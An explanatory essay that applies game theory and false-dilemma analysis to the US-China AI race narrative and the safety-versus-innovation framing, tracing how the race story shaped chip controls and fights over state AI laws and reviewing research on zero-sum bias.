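# Zero-sum framings in AI policy: the US-China race and safety versus innovation

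## What makes a situation zero-sum, and what makes a choice a false dichotomy?

A zero-sum framing presents a decision as a contest in which whatever one side gains, the other must lose. Two such framings recur in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. One is the race story, which holds that the United States and China are racing to lead in AI and that whichever gets there first wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The other framing sets safety against innovation, and holds that a country must choose between making AI safe and letting it advance quickly.

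"Getting there" means different things to different speakers. It can mean having the best frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), or being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all cognitive work, or to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. In the most dramatic versions, it means gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals.

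The US-China race framing is about two players whose interests clash, while the safety-versus-innovation framing is about two goods that the same player wants. Game theory has tools for checking the first kind of claim, and checking the second takes only elementary logic and one diagram from economics.

### Players, outcomes and payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, the outcomes that depend on their combined actions, and the players' preferences among those outcomes. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, including money, safety, prestige or fear of the rival.

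A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is always an equal loss for the other, so the two share no interests. Chess is the usual example. The mathematician John von Neumann laid the foundation for the theory in 1928, when he proved that each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy, possibly a randomized one, that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does. He also proved that the opponent has a strategy that keeps the player from averaging any better. In such a game it makes sense to prepare for the rival's most damaging move, because the rival has every reason to make it.

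In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to a fixed number that need not be zero, as when two firms that care only about market share divide 100 percent of a market. Subtracting 50 percentage points from each share makes the total zero without changing either firm's best move. Game theorists therefore treat constant-sum and zero-sum games as equivalent.

But a fixed stock of something does not make a situation zero-sum. When a burglar steals a wedding ring to melt it down, one ring changes hands, but the owner loses far more than the burglar gains. The LessWrong post *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* warns against this confusion, and a commenter suggests saying "zero-sum in X". An election, for example, is zero-sum in seats, yet every party may prefer an orderly election to a violent one.

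A situation is not zero-sum if both sides prefer even one outcome to another. These outcomes can be risks. For example, two hostile states that both prefer a 1 percent chance of nuclear war to a 10 percent chance are not in a zero-sum situation. Conversely, if two players rank every pair of prospects, including gambles, in opposite order, their game is zero-sum once the payoffs are put on suitable scales. The game theorist Robert Aumann stated this in 1987, and textbooks repeated it without a proof until *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) gave two proofs. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) have since proved a more general version.

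Few real conflicts are zero-sum by this test. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, held that completely opposed interests would arise in a war of extermination and "otherwise not even in war". He called the ordinary case a mixed-motive game, in which the sides compete over some outcomes and share an interest in reaching or avoiding others. Strikes, price wars and nuclear deterrence are all examples. The background paper for the Nobel Prize (2005) in economics, which Schelling shared with Aumann, singles out his shift of attention away from games like chess. The idea is less obvious than it sounds. In a later preface, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on arms control, had always assumed that conflict and common interest were separable, and learned from Schelling's book that both could be present throughout a single relationship.

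Still, a situation can pass this test even if the shared preference is slight or the players have no way to act on it. What they should do depends on the whole pattern of payoffs.

### Four games between two AI developers

Suppose two rival developers, A and B, each choose between caution (long testing before release) and speed. In each table below, the first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

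In the first case, the two developers compete for a market of fixed size and care only about their share. If both work at the same pace, each gets half. If only one hurries, it gets 60 percent. Each developer's payoff is the number of percentage points its share is above or below half.

**Zero-sum**

| | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A fast** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

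A and B each do better by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry, and each gets half the market, just as it would have if both had been careful. They have nothing to negotiate about, and neither can gain by telling the other its plans.

Now suppose hurried releases cause accidents that hurt both developers, perhaps by turning the public against AI. In the remaining tables, each developer ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

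**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Speed is still the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. But when both developers choose speed, they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would have got if both had been cautious. Good intentions and promises do not help, because each developer would break the promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it. An enforceable agreement that changes the payoffs can help, as can repeated dealings in which cheating today brings retaliation tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The pair did not defect in every round, as the logic of a single round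 would suggest.

**Chicken**

| | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game of chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. In an AI race with this structure, an accident is so bad that each side would rather fall behind than hurry when the other hurries. A should hurry if B is careful and be careful if B hurries. Each wants to be the one that hurries, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never slow down. If both commit to hurrying, both get their worst outcome.

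**Stag hunt**

| | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, each developer likes mutual caution best, so neither wants to rush if the other is careful. But a developer that expects the other to rush will rush too, and then both are stuck at 2. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, and we treat the ranks as amounts, caution is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and speed is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Caution is therefore better when *p* is greater than one half.

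These last three games differ only slightly in how players rank the outcomes. Swapping the ranks of "I am careful while the rival hurries" and "we both hurry" turns a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. Swapping the ranks of "I hurry alone" and "we are both careful" turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt instead. Much of the argument about AI races is therefore about two questions of fact and value: whether falling behind is worse than a shared disaster, and whether winning alone is better than being safe together.

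### What goes wrong when someone picks the wrong game

A government that is in a stag hunt but believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will expect its rival to cheat at any opportunity, so it will demand near-perfect verification or refuse to negotiate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think advocates of a race to superintelligence make this mistake. They assume that a state cares above all about survival, and that a race brings serious risks of war, of losing control of the technology and of extreme concentration of power at home. Under these assumptions, a state prefers mutual restraint even to racing while its rival holds back, which makes the race a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma).

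Their illustrative payoffs give each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race, with 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for its restrained rival. By the same arithmetic as before, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks the chance of the other's restraint is above one in nine. Verification would have to be decent, but it could be far from perfect. This result depends on states ranking mutual restraint above racing alone. A government confident that it could control superintelligence, and eager for the dominance it might bring, could well rank them the other way. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the demand for strict verification would be sensible.

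Errors in the other direction are just as harmful. A developer that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will rely on the rival's word and end up with a payoff of 1. One that mistakes chicken for a prisoner's dilemma will hurry whatever it expects the rival to do, and meet a rival doing the same. A player that treats any of the three games as zero-sum will reject every agreement the rival wants, assuming that anything good for the rival must be harmful to itself. It will also keep quiet when it should communicate, since, as Schelling observed, pure conflict rewards secrecy, while mixed-motive games also call for players to signal their intentions.

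A verbal description is seldom enough to identify which game is being played. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the AI model GPT-5.1 to review 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks and select, from six standard games, those that could plausibly describe each entry. The model found strategic interaction in 604 entries and matched each of these with three games on average. The researchers designed the sorting to be inclusive, so the average probably overstates the ambiguity. But anyone who calls a situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma" still needs to specify how the outcomes are ranked.

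### Why a contest with one winner need not be zero-sum

"Competitive" means only that the players want some things they cannot all have. "Winner-take-all" means one player gets the whole prize. Neither term covers what the players might lose while competing.

Suppose two developers have equal chances at a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. If both are careful, each can expect 5. If both hurry, their chances against each other are still equal, but there is a 10 percent risk of an accident in which the prize is destroyed and each loses 50. Each can then expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 50, or −0.5. Only one can win in either case, but both prefer the careful contest. Rendall and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence as one that at most one party could win and all of humanity could lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result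 in a formal model of two states. Both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race if they judge losing control to be bad enough, even when the winner's advantage is set at its maximum.

Defenders of the race story have a serious reply, which is that some states may care more about how they compare with a rival than about how well they do. If the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table are amounts of power, and each side values only its margin over the other, then mutual caution and a mutual race are both worth 0 to each side, while hurrying alone is worth 3 to the side that hurries and −3 to the other. The game becomes zero-sum, and speed is the right choice. The same happens to chicken and the stag hunt. So if rivalry between two states were only about relative position, the zero-sum reading would be correct.

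But a state that cared only about its margin over its rival would be indifferent between shared prosperity and shared ruin, because the margin is zero in both. Most governments surely care about more than that, although many give some weight to relative position. The more weight they give it, the less room there is for agreement.

### False dichotomies and real trade-offs

Anyone who says "either we do this or we do that" is asserting that these are the only options and that they exclude each other, as Scribbr's *How does the false dilemma fallacy work?* explains. If either assertion is wrong, the choice is a false dichotomy.

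The first assertion fails when there is a third option. "Either we release frontier models without restrictions or we stop building them" leaves out releasing them after tests or only to selected users, among other options. People often make this error by treating opposites as if they were the only possibilities. Fallacy Files' *The Black-or-White Fallacy* contrasts "hot or not hot", which covers every case, with "hot or cold", which leaves out mild days. "Either America leads in AI or China does" has the same flaw as "hot or cold". The two countries cannot both lead in the same thing at the same time, but they can be level, or a third country can lead.

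The second assertion is false when one can have both. For example, "Either a company spends its money on safety or it spends it on better products" is wrong when the same work improves both, such as a test that catches dangerous behaviour and ordinary bugs.

Logicians disagree about the details. Conces and Walters (2023) complain that textbook accounts are messy, and Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, separates two fallacies that people often confuse. A disjunctive syllogism is an argument by elimination, such as "we must race or surrender; surrender is unthinkable; therefore we race." The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to dispute the premise that these are the only two options. That objection will sometimes fail, because, as Palomar College's *False Dilemma* points out, some dilemmas are real and there may be no good option.

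Real conflicts between two goods are usually matters of degree. A chart can show this, with safety along the bottom, speed of progress up the side, and a dot for each way of running an AI company with a given staff and budget. The dots fill a region whose outer edge is the trade-off frontier, the set of best available combinations of the two goods.

Suppose a company scores 4 for safety and 5 for progress, but could score 6 and 7 by managing the same resources better. It is below the frontier of what those resources allow, so it can improve both. Once it reaches the frontier at 6 and 7, more of one requires less of the other, and its next step might be 8 for safety and 6 for progress. More safety requires less progress only at the frontier, so the dispute is partly about where companies actually stand. It is also about the size of the trade-off, since gaining two points of safety may be worth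 losing one of progress. New techniques can push the whole frontier outward.

Even on the frontier, "safe or fast" is a poor description because it omits every option between the two extremes. The opposite mistake is to assume that good management will always remove the conflict.

Schelling used the same chart for games, with one player's payoff on each axis and each possible outcome marked as a point. In a zero-sum game, all the points lie on a downward-sloping line, so every outcome is on the frontier and no move from one to another benefits both players. In a mixed-motive game, at least one point lies above and to the right of another, so both players would gain by moving from the lower point to the higher one.

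### Framings and models

A framing is a way of presenting an issue that selects what counts as the problem and which answers seem available. A model is a set of assumptions stated clearly enough to work out their consequences and test them against evidence. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a framing. It presents falling behind as the problem and going faster as the natural answer, but leaves open what winning would mean, how long the winner's lead would last and what the runner-up would get.

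Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if two things were true. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains through their own projects. The technology would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still threaten retaliation can't simply be forced to submit. Spelling out conditions like these can turn a slogan into a model, since people can debate each condition and look for evidence on it.

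An explicit model can still be false. The payoff tables above leave out third countries, divided governments and firms with their own aims, and Schelling cautioned that conclusions drawn from assumptions of rational behaviour may be "either a good approximation of reality or a caricature". A framing, meanwhile, can be fair. If two companies are bidding for a single contract, it is accurate to say that one will win and the other will lose, as long as nobody applies that description to the rest of their dealings.

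## How did the story of an AI race with China spread, and what has it been used for?

The story of an AI race with China took hold in the United States in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Since then, people have used it to argue both for restricting and for expanding chip sales to China, and for both more and less government involvement in AI.

### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced a goal for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some Americans took this as the start of a new technological contest, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that ranked the contest equal to or above the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about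 a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company, OpenAI, would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

Yi-Ling Lu recounts the reactions of 2017 in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer. Lu writes that technology companies soon began using the story of a race with China to ward off regulation. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" working under different rules.

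Companies that sell to the military used the story to ask for more spending. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, described the choice as "either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares training data, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The lobbying may have worked, but some officials already agreed with it. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology firms to work with the military.

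The National Security Commission on AI gave the story official standing in 2021. Congress had created the commission, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It wanted more federal money for research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

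In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials said they wanted to cut off the chips behind China's military modernisation, surveillance systems and broader economy (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). Paul Triolo's Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises the controls, traces part of the thinking to Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who had given a speech that autumn linking advanced computing to national security.

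ChatGPT came out the month after the controls. According to Transformer, worries about AGI had already played some part in the policy, and they now spread among senior officials. Three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025 the news site Axios reported that Biden's officials privately described every move as meant to "keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

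By then, influential people outside government were telling the story too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Late that year, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount.

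### One story, opposite policies

Donald Trump kept the story of an AI race with China when he returned to office in January 2025, but drew different conclusions from it. On his first day he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, so the release is very unlikely to have been the reason for his decision. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, nevertheless said R1 proved that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

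In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state AI laws and getting government agencies, above all the Pentagon, to buy AI faster. It also backed exporting complete American AI systems to allies and enforcing chip controls more strictly, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026).

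Yet in January 2026 the administration eased its chip export controls. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China, but it now considers applications for chips up to that level case by case. Phenomenal World (2025) had already described a shift in priorities, from guarding America's advantage in chips to spreading American technology around the world.

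The table shows how the aim of beating China can support policies that pull in different directions.

| Policy | Why it would help America win | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict chip sales to China | China needs the best chips to train the best models | Biden officials, Anthropic |
| Allow more chip sales to China | Chinese developers would keep relying on American hardware | Nvidia, David Sacks |
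| Spend more public money on AI | Research grants and military orders would keep America ahead | The National Security Commission on AI, Palantir, Scale AI |
| Regulate AI companies less | Rules would slow American firms and leave Chinese firms free | Andreessen Horowitz, the American Edge Project |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of winning. If winning means reaching AGI first, selling chips to China looks reckless. Sacks instead said that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, America loses out when a Chinese company builds its own chips because it cannot buy Nvidia's. Several of Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was near, which weakened the case for denying China chips.

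People have also used the story to argue for both less and more government involvement in industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that since the mid-2010s people with industry motives have mainly used talk of an arms race to resist regulation. More recently, people have used it to justify industrial policy, meaning state support for chosen industries. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2026) sees the Action Plan as a move from markets towards state influence over the whole AI industry, which it says brings federal policy "closer to the Chinese model".

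### The campaigns against state AI laws

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. There were other objections to the bill, so we can't infer from the veto how much the warning about China mattered.

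The race story was next used against state regulation of AI in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on such regulation. Supporters warned that without the moratorium America would lose the AI arms race to China (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements that year about protecting America's lead, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

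Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December, President Trump warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, more states were regulating it, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

By then the proposals in Congress offered federal rules in exchange for weaker state ones, whereas the original moratorium had offered nothing in their place. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal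 government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

None of this had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) counted three major bills on frontier AI in Congress, including a revised one from Trahan, none of which would override stronger state laws. In late November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive, though they think a federal standard is possible.

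The warning about China has been common in these campaigns, but it has not been enough to win the main votes. Even someone who fully believes in the race can reject the case for giving up safety rules, because that case depends on further assumptions. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects three assumptions behind it. These are that a lead gained through deregulation would last, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

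### Two studies of who tells the story

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how witnesses and senators talked about AI in six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, sorting the witnesses by the interests they represented, marking passages of one to six lines, and grouping the passages into themes.

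Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs, and senators expressed them too. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values, and that light regulation is the American way. William Dally of Nvidia, for example, asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects faked media, warned them not to copy China's state-driven rules. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy.

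Leach also notices a tension between witnesses' descriptions of AI as unstoppable and as so fragile that heavy regulation might stall it. The witnesses could reply that regulation would only move AI development abroad, which is coherent but depends on the race story being true.

The study is good evidence that such talk was common ground in the hearings, but weaker evidence that senators got it from industry. Leach writes that senators took up the link between free development and American values after industry witnesses had laid it out, but Coons spoke at the first hearing, months before Dally and Gupta testified at the third and fifth, so he may well have held the view already. Leach also went into the hearings looking for industry influence, and gives examples of each theme without counting how often it occurred. The size of the industry's share is unclear too. Leach counts ten of sixteen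 participants as industry representatives, although 21 people testified, and the paper's table lists the professors Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus under both academia and industry.

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how people in the technology industry have used the race story over time and compares this with the policies they wanted. It finds that the story was used to support requests for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The paper's subtitle describes technology actors as "power brokers" in the race. Lu's article draws heavily on the paper.

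OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan, for example, mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including those for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Some of these may be good policies, but it is very unlikely that competition with China favours every item on one company's list.

Researchers have also traced the careers and financial ties of people who shaped AI policy. Schmidt's commission helped shape the chip controls, and some of the people who designed them had worked at the commission or at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. Under Trump, influence shifted to other people, including Sacks, who had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and senior appointees from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI. Several of these companies also prepared for elections. In August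 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies it said would help China gain superiority.

A history like this can show who told the story and what they asked for, but it is much harder to establish what officials would have done without lobbying. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, offers a different explanation. It finds that the narrative comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security and to a contest of ideologies, because the same technology has civilian and military uses.

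The chip controls fit the explanation that officials promoted the race story out of real fear. Restrictions on sales to China cost American chipmakers money, and Nvidia has called them "misguided". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tightening them. If the race story were only a tool of big business, it would be odd for it to have led to a policy that so many large companies disliked. This explanation and the commercial one can both be right, since officials with real fears and companies with products to sell can reinforce each other.

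### What a speaker's interests can tell us

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors can't get them. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and the fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

The critics have interests and funders too. Lu discloses in Transformer that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer. Coefficient Giving also funded CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that Lu credits with shaping Biden's approach to China, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation has therefore funded both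 people who promoted the race story and people who attack it.

How the story spread and what it has been used for don't settle whether it is true. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the idea of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", and has pointed out that many of its promoters "stand to benefit from it directly", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Judging whether the race is a fiction requires evidence about China's aims, but American promoters could stand to benefit from the story even if China were racing as hard as it could.

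A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that America is falling behind, and an independent analyst would warn of this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. After hearing the analyst's warning, the listener should be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 percent, confident that America is falling behind. A company that wants a contract might give the same warning with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.9 if it were false. Its warning should raise the listener's confidence only from 50 to 51 percent.

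The company's warning is almost no evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it either. Similar warnings from ten more companies with the same incentive would add little, even though together they might sound like a consensus. Listeners learn more from evidence they can check without relying on the speaker, or from a statement that goes against the speaker's interests.

Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony shows why an interested speaker's claims about a threat and its remedy should be checked separately. He had an obvious reason to warn senators about Chinese competitors, and the competitors turned out to be real. According to the 2026 Stanford AI Index, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by only 2.7 percent in overall performance. But Zuckerberg also claimed that restrictions on American companies would cause them to fall behind, and the strength of Chinese models does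 not show that.

Many people who tell the story also plainly believe it. Lu grants that some of them have legitimate concerns, and security officials would be negligent if they ignored a rival's military use of AI. But neither sincerity nor self-interest shows whether the story is true.

### How Chinese officials and state media describe it

Chinese state media also question the motives behind American positions on AI. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down for safety and urged tighter chip controls on China. House Speaker Mike Johnson answered that a moratorium on AI development (as opposed to one on state laws) would cost America its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, presented both positions as ways of holding China back.

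Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that companies struggling to stay ahead naturally want everyone else to slow down but would not really do so themselves. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese institute for trade and economic cooperation, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying that Americans assume others will treat them the way Americans would treat others. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Foreign Ministry, said that "vicious competition" over AI serves no one's interests and called for open and inclusive development.

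These speakers have interests too. China would benefit from looser chip controls, and describing the controls as a product of American anxiety supports the case for lifting them. The article also measures who is ahead, citing the 2.7 percent gap as proof that the Americans are right to be nervous. Ma's explanation of why American companies might want a slowdown leaves open whether the dangers they cite are real.

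American race talk can also affect debates inside China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. One Chinese participant pointed to its opening line about global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

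## Do either-or framings change what people believe about AI?

Little evidence suggests that either-or framings change people's minds about AI. People sometimes see contests where there are none, and a few experiments have shifted opinion. But most messages about an arms race with China have had little effect on Americans' policy views, and polls that seem to show the public choosing between safety and speed often offered no other option.

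### Why people see contests that are not there

In *Zero-sum bias*, Meegan (2010) studied students at the University of Guelph in Canada, where instructors are not allowed to limit the number of high grades. He showed 556 students the grades of the first 19 presenters in a course of 20 and asked them to predict the last presenter's grade. Half saw mostly high grades, and the other half saw grades spread evenly around the middle. Mostly high grades suggest generous marking, which should have led students to predict a good grade. Yet 66 of the 278 students who saw them predicted a D or an F, compared with 12 of the 278 who saw the even spread (counts derived from Meegan's test statistics).

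The error occurred in only one direction. When Meegan showed other students mostly low grades, they did not predict more high ones, so the error was not simply an expectation that grades would even out. It was also easy to reduce. In a third experiment, 368 students saw mostly high grades, but half first read a reminder that students do not compete for a limited number of As. Of the 184 who read the reminder, 14 predicted a D or an F, compared with 41 of the 184 who did not.

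Meegan thought the students' zero-sum thinking was understandable, because a whole class rarely does very well in practice, and for most of human history one person's gain was often another's loss. He also worried that publicising the bias would lead people to dismiss accurate zero-sum judgments.

People make a similar mistake about trade. In *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018) described 12 everyday exchanges, such as buying a shirt or swapping soy sauce for vinegar, and asked how well off each person was afterwards. Of the 86 participants analysed, 88 percent thought that at least one exchange produced no overall gain, but on average they said this of about one in five purchases and half of the swaps. On average, they thought the buyer ended up worse off in 2.5 of the 8 purchases and the seller in only 0.5.

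Wording explains some of this. According to the supplement to *Win–Win Denial* (2021), the fuller version of the study, the number of purchases in which the buyer seemed to lose fell to 1.2 when participants were asked whether people had "benefited" instead of whether they were "better off". Giving a reason for each exchange, even one as empty as saying that Sally bought the shirt because she wanted it, lowered the share of participants who saw at least one exchange without an overall gain from 88 percent to 39 percent. People apparently forget to ask why the other side agreed to the deal. It is unclear whether a one-line reminder would work as well on opinions about a rival state.

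### When zero-sum belief comes from experience

For some people, zero-sum thinking is a general outlook. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. They asked how much people agreed with four zero-sum statements, about ethnic groups, income classes, noncitizens and trade between countries. The trade statement was that if one country makes more money, the other generally makes less. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.57), so the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

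Younger people, Black and Hispanic people, and those with the lowest incomes scored higher on average. Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans, although Republicans were more zero-sum about noncitizens. The two parties' scores overlapped a lot.

Much of this pattern fits people's experience of scarcity or exploitation. Black respondents whose ancestors had been enslaved scored higher than other Black respondents, and under slavery the enslaver's gain was the enslaved person's loss. People who had risen above their parents' economic position scored lower, by about 0.02 for each step on a five-step income scale. In a separate survey covering many countries, the researchers also found less zero-sum thinking among people who grew up during faster economic growth, but an extra percentage point of annual growth over the first 20 years of life went with a score only about 0.004 lower on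 a similar scale. These are correlations, and each is small, so experience can explain only part of zero-sum thinking.

People who scored higher on zero-sum thinking were more likely to support redistribution, immigration restrictions and spending on national defence. The most zero-sum Democrats were also unusually likely to have voted for Trump in 2016, which the researchers link to his habit of setting groups against each other, including China and the United States. The study did not cover AI, so it is a guess that the same people would find the story of a US-China AI race especially convincing.

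It is also unclear what people do once they believe they are in a zero-sum situation. *Asymmetries in Responses to Attitude Statements* predicts that they will compete and have trouble negotiating an outcome that is good for both sides. But *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* reports experiments on negotiations, job applications and decisions about entering a market, in which people avoided such situations even when this lowered their expected payoff. A citizen who believes the US is in a race with China might therefore want either to win it or to stay out of it.

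### Can a metaphor or a message change policy views?

"Race" is a metaphor, and the best-known experiments on metaphors and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, which described crime as either a beast or a virus. In one experiment, 71 percent of those who read the beast version wanted more law enforcement, compared with 54 percent of those who read the virus version.

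Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments with the same story, adding a version without a metaphor, and found that the metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that general opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and they found an effect again with updated materials. Metaphors may well have some influence, but since the effect is so sensitive to the materials, there is little reason to think that the word "race" alone could determine anyone's view of China.

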